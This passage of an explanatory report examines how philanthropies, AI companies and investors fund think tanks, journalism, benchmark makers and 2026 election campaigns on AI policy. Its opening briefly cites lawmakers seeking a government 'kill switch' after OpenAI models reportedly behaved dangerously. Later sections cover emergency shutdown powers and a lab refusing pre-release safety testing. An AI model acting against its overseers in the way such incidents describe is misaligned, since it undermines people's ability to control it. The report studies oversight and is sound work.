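By 2026 Rep. Lieu's position had changed. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report on his website, describes a bill to let the government intervene quickly when an AI system behaves dangerously. Philanthropic money was available both while he was unconvinced and afterward, so it is a poor explanation for the change, and the incidents with OpenAI's models are a better one.

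Coefficient and its grantees are still active in Washington. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a June 2026 article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, describes Horizon as still placing fellows in government. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst and former OpenAI board member, became interim director of CSET in 2025. Coefficient hired more experienced political communications staff after critical articles in Politico.

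### ControlAI and the superintelligence bills

ControlAI, a British advocacy organisation founded by Andrea Miotti, works on legislation more directly than any think tank Politico described. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that ControlAI drafted a bill to do this in Britain with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI also says that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign, partly because the public has sent them thousands of messages.

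Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel had previously worked with the group on an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

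In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar ban the same month. Their bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but the bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

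TIME covered both bills in Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and said ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". The quotation appears in Ji (2026), *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, a hostile newsletter article. Ji originally wrote that ControlAI had drafted the American bill, but issued a correction in November saying that it had written only the British one and that Wired had reported that its American division "provided input" on the other.

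The sponsors said little about ControlAI in writing. Ji found that neither sponsor's press materials disclosed who wrote the text and that the British bill's official page did not mention the group, although Sobel had thanked it in the House of Commons. The sponsors' announcement, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, names no outside adviser. ControlAI was open about its role in Britain. A sponsor can easily disclose the group's involvement, as the report on Lieu's website does by naming ControlAI among his bill's public supporters.

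Less is known about who funds ControlAI. According to Ji, its only publicly named funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. ControlAI has no general duty to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its budget he provides.

The bills would hurt Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, though Ji treats that investment as suspicious. The American pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a level the leading companies' newest models almost certainly exceed. A pause might shield Anthropic from challengers, but it would stop the company from building the products its investors are paying for. Tallinn's stated fear of uncontrolled AI is a simpler explanation for his support.

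ControlAI also works through people who hold or have held office. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading its campaign to have AI recognised as a security threat (Kamal Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Fortune, 2026). Des Browne, a former defence secretary who advises the group, called in June for Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty, the order both bills follow. Members of the Lords must register paid outside work, so the public can check whether a campaign pays a peer.

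Outside groups have long drafted bills. British campaigners routinely offer MPs ready-made texts, since backbenchers have few staff to write them. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in an American bill on bank trading reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Unlike Citigroup, which stood to profit from the bill, ControlAI sells nothing. But in both cases, legislators deciding how to vote would want to know who chose the definitions, which could be disclosed in one sentence of a press release.

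### Who funds the Tarbell Center

Tallinn's money also reaches journalism through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre, founded in 2022, trains reporters, places them in newsrooms, pays for articles and publishes the newsletter Transformer.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of public grant records, lists 17 grants between 2022 and 2026 totaling just under $26 million.

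| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven others | About $39,000 | Under 1% |

Other records broadly agree. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists eleven funders, including a few family foundations outside the AI safety field. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the centre names Coefficient as its largest donor and puts the Future of Life Institute's gift between $100,000 and $1 million. Two of the eleven funders supplied 97% of the money, so the centre's funding base is narrow.

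Tarbell has turned away one source. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, a fundraising platform, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case. The sum was about 0.1% of what Tarbell had received, so returning it is weak evidence of how Tarbell would treat a large donor.

### What fellows receive and who edits them

Tarbell fellows spend ten weeks on training, a week at a meeting near San Francisco and nine months in a newsroom. Early-career journalists earn $60,000 to $80,000, and those with at least five years' experience earn $90,000 to $110,000, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*. Hosts have included Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, TIME, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times*. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

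Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the Verge's owner told Semafor that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors (Tani 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). These rules guard well against pressure, because a donor would have to get past Tarbell, the fellow and an editor at a separate company.

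They give less protection against bias in selecting applicants. In an appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center lists journalists' scepticism about large-scale AI risks among the reasons for poor coverage, and says that few of them have engaged deeply with the evidence. An organisation that believes this may see a sceptical applicant as lacking "understanding of AI", and could reject them for that rather than for their opinions.

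Transformer's position is different, because Tarbell is its publisher. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states some core views and says that funders take no part in choosing what it covers. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised campaign groups that share Transformer's concerns, comparing them unfavourably with an industry-backed group that names its donors. The article does not show whether Transformer would criticise Coefficient.

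### Complaints about the fellows' articles

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. One was the Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell, but the article did not mention the funding. NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting rather than by the reporting itself.

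Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. He had a point about the findings, but OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers about the gift from the start, since the article was about one of the donors.

Critics complained again in 2026 that some Tarbell-funded articles carried no disclosure, and the NBC case remains the clearest documented example. In June, Schachtel complained instead in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* that Tarbell-funded articles do carry a line crediting the centre, but most readers scroll past it. He calculated from the centre's own figures that it pays an average of more than $7,600 per article. His description of the grants as buying alarm assumes that the reporters would otherwise have written less alarming articles.

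The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows for slant and found that safety and regulation were among the most common subjects and that only a handful of stories were positive. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets, which may be just as negative. Many of the subjects it listed, such as deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, are closer to what the present-harms camp worries about than to Coefficient's main concerns. Tani wrote that some fellows' stories were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

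Tani disclosed that Semafor had a conflict of its own. It had hosted a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of non-profit media declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The newsletter Amuse on X accused Tarbell of selecting journalists for their views rather than pressuring them. Its author, who had applied for a grant, said the centre asked about his past and proposed articles, which would show it his views before it paid him. Most funders ask for this, and a refusal could just mean the proposal was weak.

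### The $10 million newsroom programme

Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* on 4 October 2026 that Tarbell would move from paying individual journalists to funding whole newsrooms and projects. Tarbell aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. A year earlier, it had planned a pilot of $500,000.

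The first award was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will receive a further $250,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

Grants to news outlets can make them more dependent on a funder than fellowships do. When a fellowship ends, the newsroom loses at most one reporter, and it may keep that reporter with its own money. The newsletter Understanding AI began paying a former Tarbell fellow from its subscriptions in 2026. A podcast that relies on a $480,000 grant may close without it, so its editors have more reason to care what the funder thinks. NPR is also more vulnerable to losing a grant than it used to be, because Congress cancelled federal money for public broadcasting in 2025. If Tarbell's mix of funders stays the same,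 nearly nine-tenths of the $10 million will come indirectly from Coefficient.

### How other newsrooms take outside money

Foundations have given $11 billion to non-profit journalism worldwide since 2009, according to Media Impact Funders figures cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. The *New York Times* funds its Headway series with grants from the Ford Foundation and others, and states that funders do not choose stories or review them before publication. The usual standard, written by the Institute for Nonprofit News and adopted by newsrooms such as NOTUS, lets an outlet accept money for a particular topic but gives the donor no right to review or influence the content (AJI), and Tarbell's rules meet this standard.

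Reporters on other subjects take similar fellowships. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Non-SEJ Environmental Journalism Fellowships and Workshops* lists one from a Stanford centre that pays $7,500 for three months' work on the American West. Tarbell pays a full salary for most of a year, so it has much more influence over who covers a subject.

Report for America places reporters in local newsrooms and shares the cost. For every $25,000 it raises, the newsroom and local donors each add $12,500, so the newsroom pays a quarter. An editor who spends some of the newsroom's own money is more likely to choose a reporter because the newsroom needs one. Report for America's donors have included Meta, which gave $6.5 million, and Google, which gave $1.25 million.

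OpenAI also funds journalism programmes. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, runs a scheme with OpenAI and Microsoft to help newsrooms build their own AI tools (Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*). The money is for using AI rather than reporting on it, but newsrooms that take it also cover OpenAI.

Newsrooms do not always handle foundation funding to a high standard. Researchers who interviewed journalists anonymously found that foundation money is "often premised on editorial influence", according to Nieman Lab (2020). The American Press Institute found that few news organisations had written guidelines on outside funding. Media Impact Funders (2023) reported that funders and newsrooms had made some progress since 2015 in disclosing donors, but that questions remained.

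## Institutes and campaigns paid for by technology companies

Unlike Coefficient Giving, which sells no product, Google and OpenAI have paid institutes whose work affects their business. So has Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle. In a few of these cases, emails or contract terms became public, which makes it easier to tell whether a donor pressured a group, chose one that already agreed with it, or merely had a tie to it.

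### Google and New America

New America is a Washington think tank founded in 1999. The *New York Times* reported in August 2017 that it had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. Schmidt chaired New America's board until 2016.

One of its programmes, Open Markets, directed by the journalist Barry Lynn, argued that a few companies had gained too much power over the American economy. In 2016, when Open Markets was preparing a conference on monopoly, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn by email that she was trying to expand the think tank's relationship with Google. She asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

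On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a short statement praising the decision and urging American regulators to act too. According to the *Times*, Schmidt let Slaughter know he was displeased. The statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets, which had about ten staff, would have to leave. She wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work".

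Slaughter denied that Google had caused the break. She blamed Lynn, who she said had repeatedly refused to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it supported, including their decisions about staff. Lynn said Google's money was the reason. He took his team to a new organisation, the Open Markets Institute, which continued to criticise Google.

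This is strong evidence of pressure, even if Google asked for nothing, because Slaughter's 2016 email shows that she was already weighing Lynn's work against future grants. Her complaint about his behaviour may also have been true, and both concerns may have contributed to the decision. New America had many other funders, and $21 million over 18 years is only about $1.2 million a year, so a group can fear losing a donor's grants even when it doesn't need them to survive.

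### Epoch AI and the benchmark OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support until after this announcement.

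OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems and had the answers to most of them. Many of the mathematicians did not know this. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in January 2025 that six contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. He wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was honest but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

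Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and it set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Outsiders can use those 50 problems to check for cheating. If a model scored 25% on the problems whose answers OpenAI held and 10% on the 50 others, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The sampling error on the difference is about five percentage points, so an unfair advantage of only five points would be too small to detect.

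When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%. It listed innocent explanations for the result, including a different set of problems and less computing time per problem. Publishing an unflattering number about a paying customer is good evidence that Epoch kept its editorial independence. But Epoch had given up the right to tell people who was paying as part of the deal, to the detriment of the mathematicians and the readers of the first announcement.

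Besiroglu left that month with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all kinds of work. People who had seen Epoch as a neutral observer criticized the move. No rule about grants would have covered this kind of personal conflict of interest.

### Partnership on AI and the resignation of Access Now

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit in which companies, campaigners, academics and news organisations write voluntary guidance on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016, and Apple joined in 2017. According to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), its company partners make charitable donations, public-interest partners pay no dues, and philanthropy supplies a growing share of the budget. Companies cannot earmark their gifts for particular projects, but they can stop giving, and their staff sit in the meetings where the partners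 choose what to work on.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult campaigners systematically. The partnership also did not support the ban Access Now wanted on face recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance.

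Leibowicz, an insider who worked on the projects she describes, argues for the partnership. She says that most of its more than 120 partners have been civil society organisations since the beginning, and that its board balances public-interest bodies with companies. She adds that many campaigners want to work with companies because it makes their proposals technically better. She regards tension over the companies' role as typical of bodies of this kind.

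Her own study suggests why a majority of partners might not be a majority of those who take part in the partnership's work. It examined a contest run by Facebook to find software that detects faked videos, which the partnership helped oversee, and a code of practice for AI-generated media. Ten companies and six civil society groups took part in at least one of the two. Unlike companies, small charities can rarely spare staff for long consultations.

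None of this shows that a company told the partnership what to publish. The effect on its agenda is clearer, because a body that works by agreement among its members was unlikely to call for a ban on products that some of them sold. In June 2020, four months before Access Now left, IBM dropped general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of it to the police. These decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which suggests that public anger influenced the companies more than discussions inside the partnership had.

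### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The former British prime minister Tony Blair founded the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change in 2016. It publishes policy research and advises governments. In September 2025 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that the foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison had given it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. They also reported that the institute grew from about 200 staff to nearly 1,000 over the same period.

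Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments, and the institute urges them to collect their data in one place and use AI on it. In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison at a summit in Dubai, where Ellison said that countries should unify their data, including health records, so that AI could use it. Later that month the institute published a plan for a British national data library. Some former employees told the reporters that the institute had come to promote Oracle to the governments it advised. The institute replied that it was separate from Oracle, did not push any company's products, and worked with Oracle to help poor countries.

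Blair wanted the state to use more technology long before Ellison's large gifts. His government began a large programme to computerise the National Health Service's records in 2002 and passed a law for national identity cards in 2006. Ellison therefore had little need to change the institute's opinions, and most of its published record can be explained by his choosing a group that already agreed with him. His gifts still mattered a great deal, because they paid for the institute to grow to several times its size and promote those opinions to more governments.

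Not all of the institute's AI papers favour Oracle's business. In a June 2023 report, the institute recommended a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to study and test advanced AI. It also recommended far more public computing capacity, which would benefit any seller of cloud services. A 2024 paper had a flaw unrelated to funding. The institute estimated that AI could help with more than 40% of the tasks public-sector workers do, a figure it reached largely by asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge which tasks AI could perform. It described the method openly, so critics could challenge the estimate without raising Ellison's funding.

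The former employees' accusation is more serious because it concerns private advice. Outsiders can read the institute's reports, but not the briefings given to ministers in countries where its staff work inside government offices. Records of which suppliers those governments considered, and who recommended them, would be better evidence than the donor's name.

### AI Now's refusal of company money

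The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and is one of the technology companies' sharper critics. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, when Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google, and both companies were among its early supporters. In its reports from those years, the institute nevertheless called for strict regulation of face recognition and criticised technology companies' voluntary ethics codes.

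Whittaker helped organise the walkout of Google employees in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She said that Google later told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her. She left in July 2019. If her account is right, Google put pressure on her as her employer, and a list of AI Now's grants would not have shown that pressure.

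AI Now stopped accepting money from companies and has since relied on foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. This removes one conflict of interest and makes the institute's attacks on the companies harder to dismiss as bargaining. It also makes it harder to learn what only company staff know about their systems. Foundations, too, choose groups whose views they like, as Ellison seems to have done with Blair's institute. But AI Now's reports kept roughly the same position under company money and then under foundation money, which is some evidence that the staff hold the position themselves.

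### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Institutes try to persuade legislators, and since 2025 people who made money in AI have also funded efforts to influence which legislators get elected. Some of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and that must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025. It and its allies want a single national set of AI rules that would override state rules, and they aim to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules, according to The Next Web (2026).

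The committee's main donors in 2025 included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to the committee's own account, reported by NOTUS (2026). Two affiliates buy the advertisements, Think Big largely for Democrats and American Mission largely for Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah, Ben McAdams, because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither description concerned AI, so voters could not have learned from them why anyone was paying for the advertisements.

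The network announced much larger sums than it reported. In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its committee, Leading the Future, reported receiving $50.3 million in its filing for 2025. By 14 October 2026 the committee's total was $75.98 million, according to the FEC summary cited in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Axios gives $25 million for the first quarter of 2026, which leaves only about $700,000 for April to mid-October. Part of the gap between $140 million and $76 million went to affiliated groups that do not report to the FEC, and part was money that donors promised but did not give.

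Of the $52.16 million that Leading the Future had paid out by then, $47 million went to other committees, so adding those transfers to the affiliates' own spending would count the same dollars twice. The transfers also make the money harder to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules on political money, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were routing payments through shell companies to hide what they bought (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The complaint alone does not establish a breach.

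Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4) arm and does not have to name its donors publicly. According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, Build American AI runs campaigns against stricter AI regulation and presents them as broad public support. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that a marketing agency had offered her money to join one of these campaigns. The agency was pitching deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video describing China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the big technology companies, responded with a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). It stressed that the agency had sought out influencers with left-of-centre audiences.

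The newsletter Obsolete, also a critic of the network, describes a second episode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that a contractor paid by Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a supplier had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. Either way, people who saw the material could not tell that the AI industry's political network had paid for it.

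### Whether OpenAI stands behind the network

OpenAI says it does not fund or direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. In a June 2026 post, it described Brockman's donations as personal. Obsolete collects evidence to the contrary. Brockman gave $25 million and told *WIRED* that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the group and "helped set up" the super PAC, though he says he has had no part in its daily decisions since. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a June text message, but the company denied being one.

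Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. If so, the company gets some benefit from the group whether or not it has any control. It also gets some of the blame, and employees and public opinion have put pressure on the donors. After the network helped to defeat a candidate in New York in June 2026, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Conway, the committee's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

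### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. It consists of Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, and several super PACs. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February and gave another $20 million on 21 July. In the July announcement, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

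The February announcement was vague on this point, and many news outlets wrote that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer, again criticising its own side, thinks the confusion helped Public First because politicians and donors believed a very rich company was backing it.

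Anthropic's money can still affect an election despite the restriction on its use. A 501(c)(4) group must not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. If a group had $30 million from donors who wanted it spent only on elections, it could not spend all of it that way. Another $40 million restricted to education would allow it to, because elections would then account for $30 million of $70 million in spending. Transformer warns that the permitted share may in practice be much lower than half. Nothing published shows that Public First Action relied on this effect.

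"Education" can also come very close to campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to phone him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as political activity under the tax rules because it did not say how to vote.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that, and most of the other donors are unknown. In the second quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that backs Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC's filing lists Public First Action as the donor but doesn't show who gave Public First Action the money.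 The known donors to the Public First super PAC include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who together gave more than $2 million. Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC in April, which is funded by voluntary gifts from employees of at most $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

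Anthropic's stated reason is that AI is advancing so fast that transparency rules alone are no longer enough. It wants governments to be able to block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Such rules would bind Anthropic, which counts in its favour, but they would burden smaller competitors more heavily, as critics of licensing said in 2023. Public First Action already shared Anthropic's policy goals when Anthropic funded it.

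### What the AI money added up to

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) gives the most widely cited total. It reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the midterms, in "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". That description doesn't fit Anthropic's $40 million, which could not go to electing anyone, and it conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it funds no such group. The study also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as one industry, although their people paid for opposing campaigns. The figure is best read as a rough total of AI money in politics on all sides.

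| What the figure counts | Amount | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, all sides | Over $180 million | A campaign-finance group, September 2026 |
| Raised by the Leading the Future network | Over $140 million | The network itself, April 2026 |
| Received by the Leading the Future committee | $76 million | Federal filings, to 14 October 2026 |
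| Spent by the Leading the Future network | At least $54 million | A news count after the election |
| Raised by Public First Action | Over $80 million | The group itself, June 2026 |
| Spent by the Public First network | Over $63 million | The group itself, after the election |

The two networks therefore spent about $117 million together, well below the amount given. Unspent balances, promised gifts and undisclosed non-profit budgets could explain the difference. Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million of election spending by the Leading the Future network in federal filings. The $54 million appears to include spending on state races, which federal records leave out, such as more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida.

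Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Building the Future, another affiliate of Leading the Future, had spent $2.51 million by 1 December, all of it supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It began advertising in mid-October, but its latest reported fundraising total, for the end of September, was zero, so voters who saw its advertisements could not look up its donors. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports from the December filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also each gave $2.5 million to President Trump's super PAC. Musk's $486 million was more than four times what the two AI networks spent, but most of it supported Republicans in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

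### What the candidates did with the help

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much, so his loss is weak evidence that the industry's money decided the race. The campaign against him may still have made other legislators afraid to write similar laws.

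Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but that record is less impressive because many of them held safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, stresses that the network's largest general-election effort failed. The network spent more than $4.1 million on Graham, who lost in a strongly Republican state.

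Backing a candidate who would win anyway can still secure a friendly hearing afterwards, though how much it secures is uncertain. Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy organisation, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this subject more than they feared AI spending. The election-day exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

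Leading the Future may not need to change many legislators' minds. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block one. Few of the donations show a change of mind on either side. Foushee in North Carolina, whom Public First helped, already co-chaired a House Democratic commission on AI, and other beneficiaries had written AI laws. With those gifts, the donors were trying to elect more people who already agreed with them.

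According to Libnanews, the Democratic National Committee responded to outside spending in general by requiring candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination to promise to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups if they want to join its official debates. The rule does not cover campaigns purely about a policy issue, the kind of work to which Anthropic restricted its gifts.

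### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI questioned its critics' funding. Musk was suing the company over its plan to change from a business controlled by a non-profit into a more conventional one, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. The recipients included the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws. NBC News reported the subpoenas in the article by a Tarbell fellow that OpenAI objected to.

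Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home in August while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena covered Encode's funding, any involvement by Musk, and private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and the legislature was then considering. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate the group. Johnston said that the demand to the Midas Project covered its contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees, and that insurers afterwards declined to cover his group.

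Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. He argued that it was reasonable to ask who paid the several organisations that appeared to oppose the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that deputies often deliver them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

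It was reasonable to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk's money, because he had once funded it. Encode could have answered the same question with a short list of donors or a sworn statement. The request for messages about a pending bill had much less to do with Musk's lawsuit, and it is the strongest evidence for Calvin's reading. OpenAI funded none of these groups, so it had no grant to threaten. A subpoena instead imposes legal costs that a group with a handful of staff can barely afford, and makes its donors and sources aware that their names might become public.

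The Supreme Court's First Choice ruling concerned a state official's demand for donor records, so it does not settle what a company may ask for in a private lawsuit. The groups continued to criticise OpenAI, and SB 53 became law in September 2025. It is harder to know whether other groups kept quiet to avoid the same treatment. The best evidence would come from small non-profits that considered commenting on the restructuring and decided against it.

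## Non-profits that test AI companies' models

OpenAI's subpoenas took up its critics' time and money, but the critics could go on writing about public facts without the company's help. An evaluator needs a company's permission to test a model before release or to read internal records, and the company can refuse permission or withdraw it.

Suppose ten donors each give an evaluator a tenth of its budget, and six companies let it test unreleased models. If a donor leaves, the evaluator loses 10% of its income and can look for another donor, but if a company leaves, it loses a sixth of the companies it tests and can't get that company's models from anyone else. A cautious director might therefore worry more about offending a company than a donor.

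### How companies limit access

Even a government body with its own budget can be refused access to a company's model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could not require Anthropic to allow the test. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

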